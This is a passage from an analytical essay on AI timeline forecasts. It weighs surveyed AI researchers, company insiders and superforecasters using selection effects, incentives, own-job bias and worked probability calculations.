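
Amodei made the two forecasts about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, without specifying whose code he meant. Both were wrong for the software industry as a whole. In October 2025 he said that the first, 90% within three to six months, had come true inside Anthropic. But Anthropic reported that in May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Both statements could be accurate if some teams were well above the average. Even so, if Anthropic as a whole hadn't reached 90% after 14 months, the forecast was too fast by a factor of at least two.

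Amodei's March 2025 forecast was too early, but someone who believed it would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who expected programmers to keep typing most of their own code. Amodei also said at the time that people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. That has held up, and it is one reason not to treat the share of code AI writes as the share of the job it does.

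OpenAI's goal is the clearest success. It had a date, the company announced it eleven months ahead, and it concerned AI research itself. But OpenAI set the target, decided what counts as an intern, controlled how many people and chips to devote to it, and then judged the result. That gave it an advantage over someone answering a survey. Outside evidence is at least compatible with the company's judgment. The models in InnovationEval could run a research project from beginning to end, but someone would have had to check their write-ups carefully, as one might with an intern's.

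Christiano's forecast gave only an 8% chance to something that happened, so it may have been wrong in the opposite direction from Amodei's. One such event doesn't show that the estimate was bad, because events with an 8% chance do happen. But it is a reminder that people with experience of the leading companies can also underestimate the pace of progress. Forecasts like this one rarely appear in articles about failed predictions.

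### Why remembered quotations mislead

Bold forecasts that fail make good stories, so people may remember them more often than forecasts that come true. Suppose insiders make 200 dated forecasts and half come true. If people remember one in five of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, they will remember 20 failures and five successes. Anyone judging by those 25 forecasts would conclude that insiders are wrong 80% of the time.

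Selection can also favor predictions that came true. A company will readily repeat a prediction that its founder got right, and when enough people make predictions, someone will be right by chance. Admirers and critics of the same company can therefore both compile an impressive list of predictions to support their view.

People tend to drop the probability when they repeat a forecast. An executive who thinks something has a 30% chance of happening by next year may say that it "could" happen, and a headline writer may change that to "will". If it doesn't happen, the forecast looks like a failure, even though the executive thought it probably wouldn't happen. To judge whether 30% was right, we would need to count how many of many such 30% forecasts came true.

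Other statements are too vague to score. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon", which sets no date by which he could be proved wrong. When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested two and a half years for companies run by two or three people with AI, Altman agreed and thought AI would be capable of it sooner. That forecast can be scored once the two and a half years have passed, which they haven't yet.

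The surveys avoid these problems because AI Impacts fixed the questions in advance, put each one to a random group of respondents and kept all the answers, including those that proved wrong. Their weakness is the choice of questions. The 2016 list includes many video games and other subjects that interested researchers at the time. Angry Birds may remain unbeaten mainly because no leading lab has cared enough to try. The surveys also can count a task as feasible before any lab has done it, so some of the misses in robotics and games may be smaller than they look.

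A fairer comparison would ask insiders and outsiders the same dated questions and publish every answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that partly meets this standard, with about half its questions on benchmarks related to AI research. But the organizers recruited participants mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, and respondents were mostly junior, with fairly short timelines. The survey therefore can't be used to score the forecasts of company leaders or the authors AI Impacts surveyed.

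### From a task to a job

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong because it was based on only one part of their job, and forecasts about AI researchers could be wrong for the same reason. He saw that neural networks were becoming very good at reading medical images and advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. AI did become good at reading images, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton later said that his forecast had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis.

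A success on a narrow task does tell one something about the whole job, but often not much. Imagine someone who gives a 20% chance that AI research will be fully automatable by 2035. If it will be, then AI would very probably have solved a long-standing mathematics problem by now, say with a probability of 90%. If it won't be, AI might still have solved one, because proofs are so easy to check, say with a probability of 60%. After seeing AI solve the problem, this person should believe in automation by 2035 with a probability of

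$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.6}\approx 0.27$$

A result that came 24 years ahead of the forecast raises the probability from 20% to 27%. The inputs are invented, but any result that is fairly likely in both cases, as this one was, changes the probability only slightly. Suppose instead that AI ran a research program alone for six months and produced work that experts valued. If that had a 50% chance of happening by now in the first case and a 5% chance in the second, seeing it would raise the probability from 20% to 71%.

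The direction of the errors may be more informative than any one success. The three 2023 forecasts in the table all concern tasks that researchers do, and all three dates now look too late, one by decades. Since the same people gave dates that were too late for these parts of research, it would be a little surprising if their date for the whole job were exactly right.

But those forecasts are all about tasks. The surveys' only forecast about a whole occupation that is nearly due is the one for truck drivers, and the 2016 respondents probably expected automation too soon. Machines could drive on an open highway fairly early, but the rest of the job has taken much longer. AI research may not follow the same course, because driving is physical and dangerous in a way that research isn't.

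## Whose judgment deserves more weight

Published researchers, company insiders and superforecasters have never all forecast the same events over the same years, so nobody can rank them by past accuracy. The alternative is to compare what each group's members know about current systems, how much they have thought about the question, what they gain from a particular answer, how they came to be in the group, and how well people like them forecast in general.

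| | Published researchers | Company insiders | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of current systems | Firsthand, but mostly of public models | Firsthand, including unreleased models | Mostly secondhand |
| Thought given to the question | 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about it | Regular discussion at work | Repeated surveys, and months of debate in one tournament |
| Incentives | Anonymous, with the same $50 for any answer | Salaries, shares and investors to persuade | A reputation for accuracy |
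| Selection into the group | A recent paper in a leading venue; 15% replied | Believers are more likely to join | A good record, mostly on short-term questions |
| Forecasting skill | Little evidence of any | Little evidence of any | Good on short, well-defined questions |

### What the surveyed researchers bring

AI Impacts' respondents are AI researchers themselves, and they had little reason to say anything they didn't believe. Grace and colleagues promised to anonymize the results and paid respondents the same amount whatever they answered. An academic worried about looking like a crank could give an early date without colleagues finding out. But people who never hear a colleague defend early dates may not take them seriously even in private, and anonymity doesn't fix that.

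Most of the researchers surveyed hadn't thought much about when HLMI would come, and only 7.6% had thought about it "a great deal". Responses to another question suggest that the rest had rarely discussed their forecasts with each other. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot", yet the dates people gave ranged from a few years to centuries away.

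Respondents might have given different dates if they had thought more about the question, but the published breakdowns of HLMI forecasts don't separate people by how much they had thought about it. A related question asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median answer was 9% among people who had thought about that question a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. This difference doesn't show that thinking changed anyone's mind, because people may think more about a danger they already believe in.

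The respondents could also differ from the people who ignored the invitation. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which matters if they expect faster progress. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of respondents worked in industry. Then about 33% of non-respondents did, and about 31% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. If industry researchers gave some event a 50% chance and everyone else gave it 30%, correcting for the underrepresentation of industry would raise the average from 34% to 36%. This kind of participation bias can't explain a disagreement of several decades. "Industry" also includes all kinds of companies, so even a perfect correction wouldn't show what staff at the leading AI companies think.

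Neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to HLMI forecasts. It's tempting to conclude that seniority doesn't matter, but the groups in these comparisons had only 36 to 65 people each. If individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 55 people is

$$1.96\times 30\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{55}}\approx 11$$

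points. Senior researchers could have given noticeably different forecasts without the difference showing up as significant.

### Do people think their own job is safe?

Someone who puts AI researcher last may find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own work. Polls of the general public often find that people expect automation to affect other jobs more than their own. In a 2017 Pew poll, 30% of Americans thought robots would replace their own job, while 53% thought robots would replace software engineers and 77% fast food workers, according to Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017). Two years earlier, 65% of American workers expected machines to take over a large share of human work, but 80% expected their own jobs to survive the next 50 years with little change, as *Debating the Future of Work* reports. Last winter, employed people still told the Philadelphia Fed, a regional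 arm of the US central bank, that AI was affecting the job market but not their own jobs.

These polls cover ordinary workers, and there seems to be no published study of the same bias among AI researchers. Even for ordinary workers, the gap between their predictions for society and for themselves doesn't prove bias. If machines replace one worker in eight, everyone can correctly predict job losses while seven in eight correctly predict that they will keep their own jobs. In a German survey, 13% of employees thought a machine was likely to replace them, close to a separate estimate that 12% of German jobs were at risk.

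*What is Work For?* (2026) finds that American and British workers see AI as worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India see it as worse for themselves than for society. Still, the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*.

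Using AI a lot may make people less complacent. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, reasoned that if people take reassurance from using AI ("I have tried it, and it can't do my job"), heavy users who worry about society should be less likely to worry about themselves. It found that they were more likely to worry about themselves. AI researchers are among the heaviest users, so if the result applies to them, they should be less inclined than other people to exempt their own job. However, the study measured concern rather than forecasts.

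The closest comparison is with tax professionals. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), they estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations machines could already do. Their ranking of the occupations was similar to that of outside experts, who also rated tax advisors and auditors as less exposed than tax clerks. But most of the professionals underestimated the share for all four occupations, so they were too cautious about automation in general, not just about one favored job.

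AI experts have also been cautious about automation in general. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found that experts in AI and robotics considered fewer occupations at risk, and expected high-level machine intelligence several decades later, than non-experts did. But general caution would make every date late, and AI Impacts' respondents put truck driving only about 12 years away, so something else has to explain why they put their own job so much later.

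AI researchers may place their own job among the last to be automated because they know its difficulties, while other jobs look simpler from outside. Wishful thinking would produce the same ranking but call for a different correction. If researchers flatter themselves, their date for AI researcher should move earlier. If they underestimate what surgeons and truck drivers do, the dates for those jobs should move later and the date for AI researcher can stay where it is.

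Some survey answers are evidence against a strong bias among respondents toward their own work. They expected machines to write a good machine learning paper slightly before machines could routinely produce publishable mathematics, which is outside the respondents' own field. Many also named an occupation they expected to outlast AI research by decades. Company insiders do similar work but expect AI to take over most or all of it soon, so being an AI researcher doesn't in itself make people think the job is safe.

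A proper test would ask AI researchers and another profession, say biologists, about both jobs. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the number of years AI researchers expect before AI research and biology become fully automatable, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the biologists' answers. The average own-job effect is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_A-a_B)-(b_A-b_B)\right]$$

because any real difference in difficulty between the jobs cancels out. If AI researchers answered 60 and 40 years, and biologists answered 45 and 55, the effect would be 15 years. It would include both wishful thinking and better knowledge of one's own job, but at least its size would no longer be a guess.

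### What insiders see early

Insiders see the most capable systems first and know them best. As Field and colleagues note, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. A forecaster who had used the model during those months knew things about it that outsiders could not.

But getting access to models several months early can't explain a disagreement of several decades. AI Impacts ran its last survey about seven months after GPT-4 came out. By then, respondents could have tried everything that OpenAI's staff had tried a year before, yet their dates for AI researcher still averaged no earlier than the 2050s. If early access were the main cause, outsiders should adopt the insiders' view of any given year soon afterward.

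A better reason to defer to insiders is that they have information outsiders don't. Companies know which experiments failed, how much work their staff hand over to AI, and how large the next training runs will be. METR's team saw some of this information at Anthropic. Its findings support the insiders' claim that progress has sped up, but they fall well short of showing that full automation is close.

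### Shares, investors and who joins

Company leaders have to persuade investors to provide large sums. One start-up founder in Field and colleagues' study thought the leading companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year. Staff who own shares also gain when investors expect a lot from the company, so they have a reason to talk up its prospects and perhaps to believe what they say.

It's hard to know how much to discount employees' forecasts because of their shareholdings. People who expect AI research to be automated soon should be more willing to take their pay in shares, so the shareholding may be a result of the belief. Former staff aren't necessarily neutral either, since they may have kept their shares. A sensible first step would be to compare the forecasts of employees with large and small holdings, which no study seems to have done.

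The companies' spending may not be separate evidence that their forecasts are sincere. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, put the annual investment of four large technology companies in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion. They also write that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often those that invest the most, and that the forecasts and the spending seem to justify each other. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears that a competitor will get there first, even if it thinks the chance of success is modest.

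Hiring could produce much of the divide even if both groups had the same evidence. Suppose that, out of 1,000 researchers, half expect early automation and half doubt it. If AI companies hire 30% of the believers and 10% of the sceptics, they employ 150 believers and 50 sceptics, so 75% of their staff expect early automation. Among the 800 researchers outside the companies, the share is 44%. Nobody in this example has learned anything or changed their mind, so the majority inside the companies is not evidence that early automation is more likely.

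Selection would matter less if people joined because they understood something others had missed. Some may have, but others may have refused to join because they saw a flaw in the argument, and we can't distinguish between these two cases by counting people.

### Warnings that invite regulation

The waiting period Amodei proposes between generations of leading models would bind Anthropic as much as its competitors. A company that only wanted to impress customers and investors would have little reason to ask for limits on its own work.

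Warnings can still be useful to the company that makes them. Saying that a product is powerful enough to need government control makes it sound impressive, and a large company can afford paperwork that would put a small one out of business. An expensive licence would hurt start-ups most, but a delay between generations of leading models would hurt the companies that have such models and give those just behind them time to catch up. Marketing alone is a poor explanation for a proposal like this, though self-interest may have shaped the details.

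It is an even poorer explanation for the open letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed. One signature among so many brings hardly any publicity, and the signers' shares could lose value if AI development were limited. Field and colleagues' interviews may be the best evidence of sincerity, because the participants were anonymous and had no investors to impress.

Many insiders, then, probably believe what they say. This removes one reason to discount their forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Hinton appears to have been sincere in his mistaken forecast about radiologists.

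### When experts forecast well

Experts tend to forecast well when similar events happen often and they soon learn whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues contrast weather forecasting, which competing groups have refined over decades, with forecasting advanced AI, where the relevant events are too rare to give regular feedback. AI researchers' knowledge of the technology is useful, but none of them has watched a series of research occupations become fully automatable and learned from earlier mistakes about when it would happen.

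In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political predictions, experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but those who combined many considerations did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. This is a reason to be wary of insiders, since the leading AI companies have bet heavily on one idea, that models keep improving as developers give them more computing power and data. That idea has worked remarkably well so far, though.

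The main argument for giving superforecasters more weight comes from Tetlock's later work. Sarma and colleagues summarize it as showing that the combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of specialists on well-specified questions. Superforecasters also have no product to sell, and they lose standing when they are wrong.

Superforecasters, however, earned their reputation mostly on questions that are settled within months or a few years. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. Superforecasters also depend on what researchers and companies publish, and they have underestimated recent progress on AI tests about as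 badly as the experts did.

Superforecasters' predictions about AI in general no longer differ much from those of experts on the LEAP panel, so choosing between the two groups now makes little difference. In spring 2026, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity by 2040, and superforecasters gave 34%. Experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture by then, and superforecasters gave 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute published no separate figures for company insiders in that survey.

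A forecaster's past revisions are another clue to their skill. Forecasters who use all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made that change. On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such a long run in one direction suggests that its users reacted too slowly, although a series of real surprises could have had the same effect. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, moved his date in the other direction, from about 2027 to about 2030.

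Forecasts of AGI can also stay about the same number of years away as time passes. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, which found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they made the forecast, and that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's. The 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away. Three years later, LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away and its superforecasters put it 21 years away, assuming it arrives this century. This is what we would see if many people were giving a habitual answer, but it could be a coincidence, especially since AI Impacts' earlier surveys gave much longer waits.

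Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to skill at forecasting.

### How many separate opinions?

Numbers of people are a poor guide to the weights, because people in the same group tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ people are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

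independent ones. The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 work in many countries and subfields. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent people. Employees of a few companies talk to each other, read the same internal results and mostly share one theory of progress. With a correlation of 0.4, 1,100 of them would be worth between two and three.

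If everyone were equally well informed, those invented correlations would justify giving the surveyed researchers about four times as much weight as the insiders. But each insider probably knows more about current systems than each respondent did, which is a reason to make the weights more equal, though how much more is a matter of judgment.

### How much the weights matter

Suppose researchers give an event a 15% chance and insiders give it 70%. Both figures are invented. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With a weight of $w$ on the researchers, the combined probability $p$ satisfies

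$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85}+(1-w)\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}$$

| Weights | Average of log-odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Three to one for researchers | 25% | 29% |
| Equal | 39% | 42.5% |
| Three to one for insiders | 55% | 56% |

The choice of weights moves the result by 30 percentage points, while the choice between the two kinds of average moves it by at most four. With log-odds, the result falls below 20% only if researchers get more than six times the weight of insiders, and it rises above 60% only if insiders get almost five times the weight of researchers. A reader who isn't that sure about either group should end up between 20% and 60%, a wide range but narrower than the disagreement between the groups.

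### The same question at the same time

The calculation makes sense only if both groups are forecasting the same event. If the researchers' 15% is for full automation as the surveys define it, and the insiders' 70% is for a system that does most of the research under human supervision, then 39% isn't the probability of either event.

The report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, wrongly describes full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment. AI Impacts told its survey respondents to ignore adoption. Wording also affects the forecasts, since asking for a year instead of a probability halved the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

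To repair the example, one would have to ask the insiders a further question: if the supervised system exists by the date in question, how likely is it that AI will also be able to do the whole job, unaided and more cheaply, by then? If they answered 40%, their probability of full automation would be

$$0.70\times 0.40=0.28$$

and the equal-weight result would fall from 39% to 21%. That is a bigger change than moving from equal weights to three to one for researchers.

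The surveyed researchers' figure also needs correcting, because they answered in October 2023. The insiders made their forecasts after seeing AI agents do much of the coding at leading companies and solve problems that respondents had thought were decades away. Averaging a 2023 figure with a 2026 one underweights this evidence, because only the 2026 figure reflects it. Respondents' dates moved a long way between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so three more years can matter a lot.

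Suppose that what has happened since 2023 is three times as likely if full automation is coming by the date in question as it is otherwise. That would multiply the researchers' odds by three and raise their 15% to about 35%. The passage of time pulls slightly the other way. If 3 of the original 15 percentage points were for the years up to 2026, in which full automation didn't arrive, the starting point should be a little over 12% instead of 15%. The table leaves out this smaller correction:

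| Invented figures | Researchers | Insiders | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 15% | 70% | 39% |
| Insiders answer about full automation | 15% | 28% | 21% |
| Researchers also take account of events since 2023 | 35% | 28% | 31% |

In the last row, the researchers expect full automation more strongly than the insiders do. This result depends entirely on the numbers chosen, and with others the insiders would still expect it much more strongly. But it shows that two ordinary corrections can be enough to close a gap that looked like a deep disagreement.

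The researchers may not have revised their views this much. People don't always connect news about AI with forecasts about jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults forecasts that placed transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed when they expected job losses. AI researchers may respond differently, and AI Impacts could find out by sending its 2023 questions to the same people again and also to company staff.
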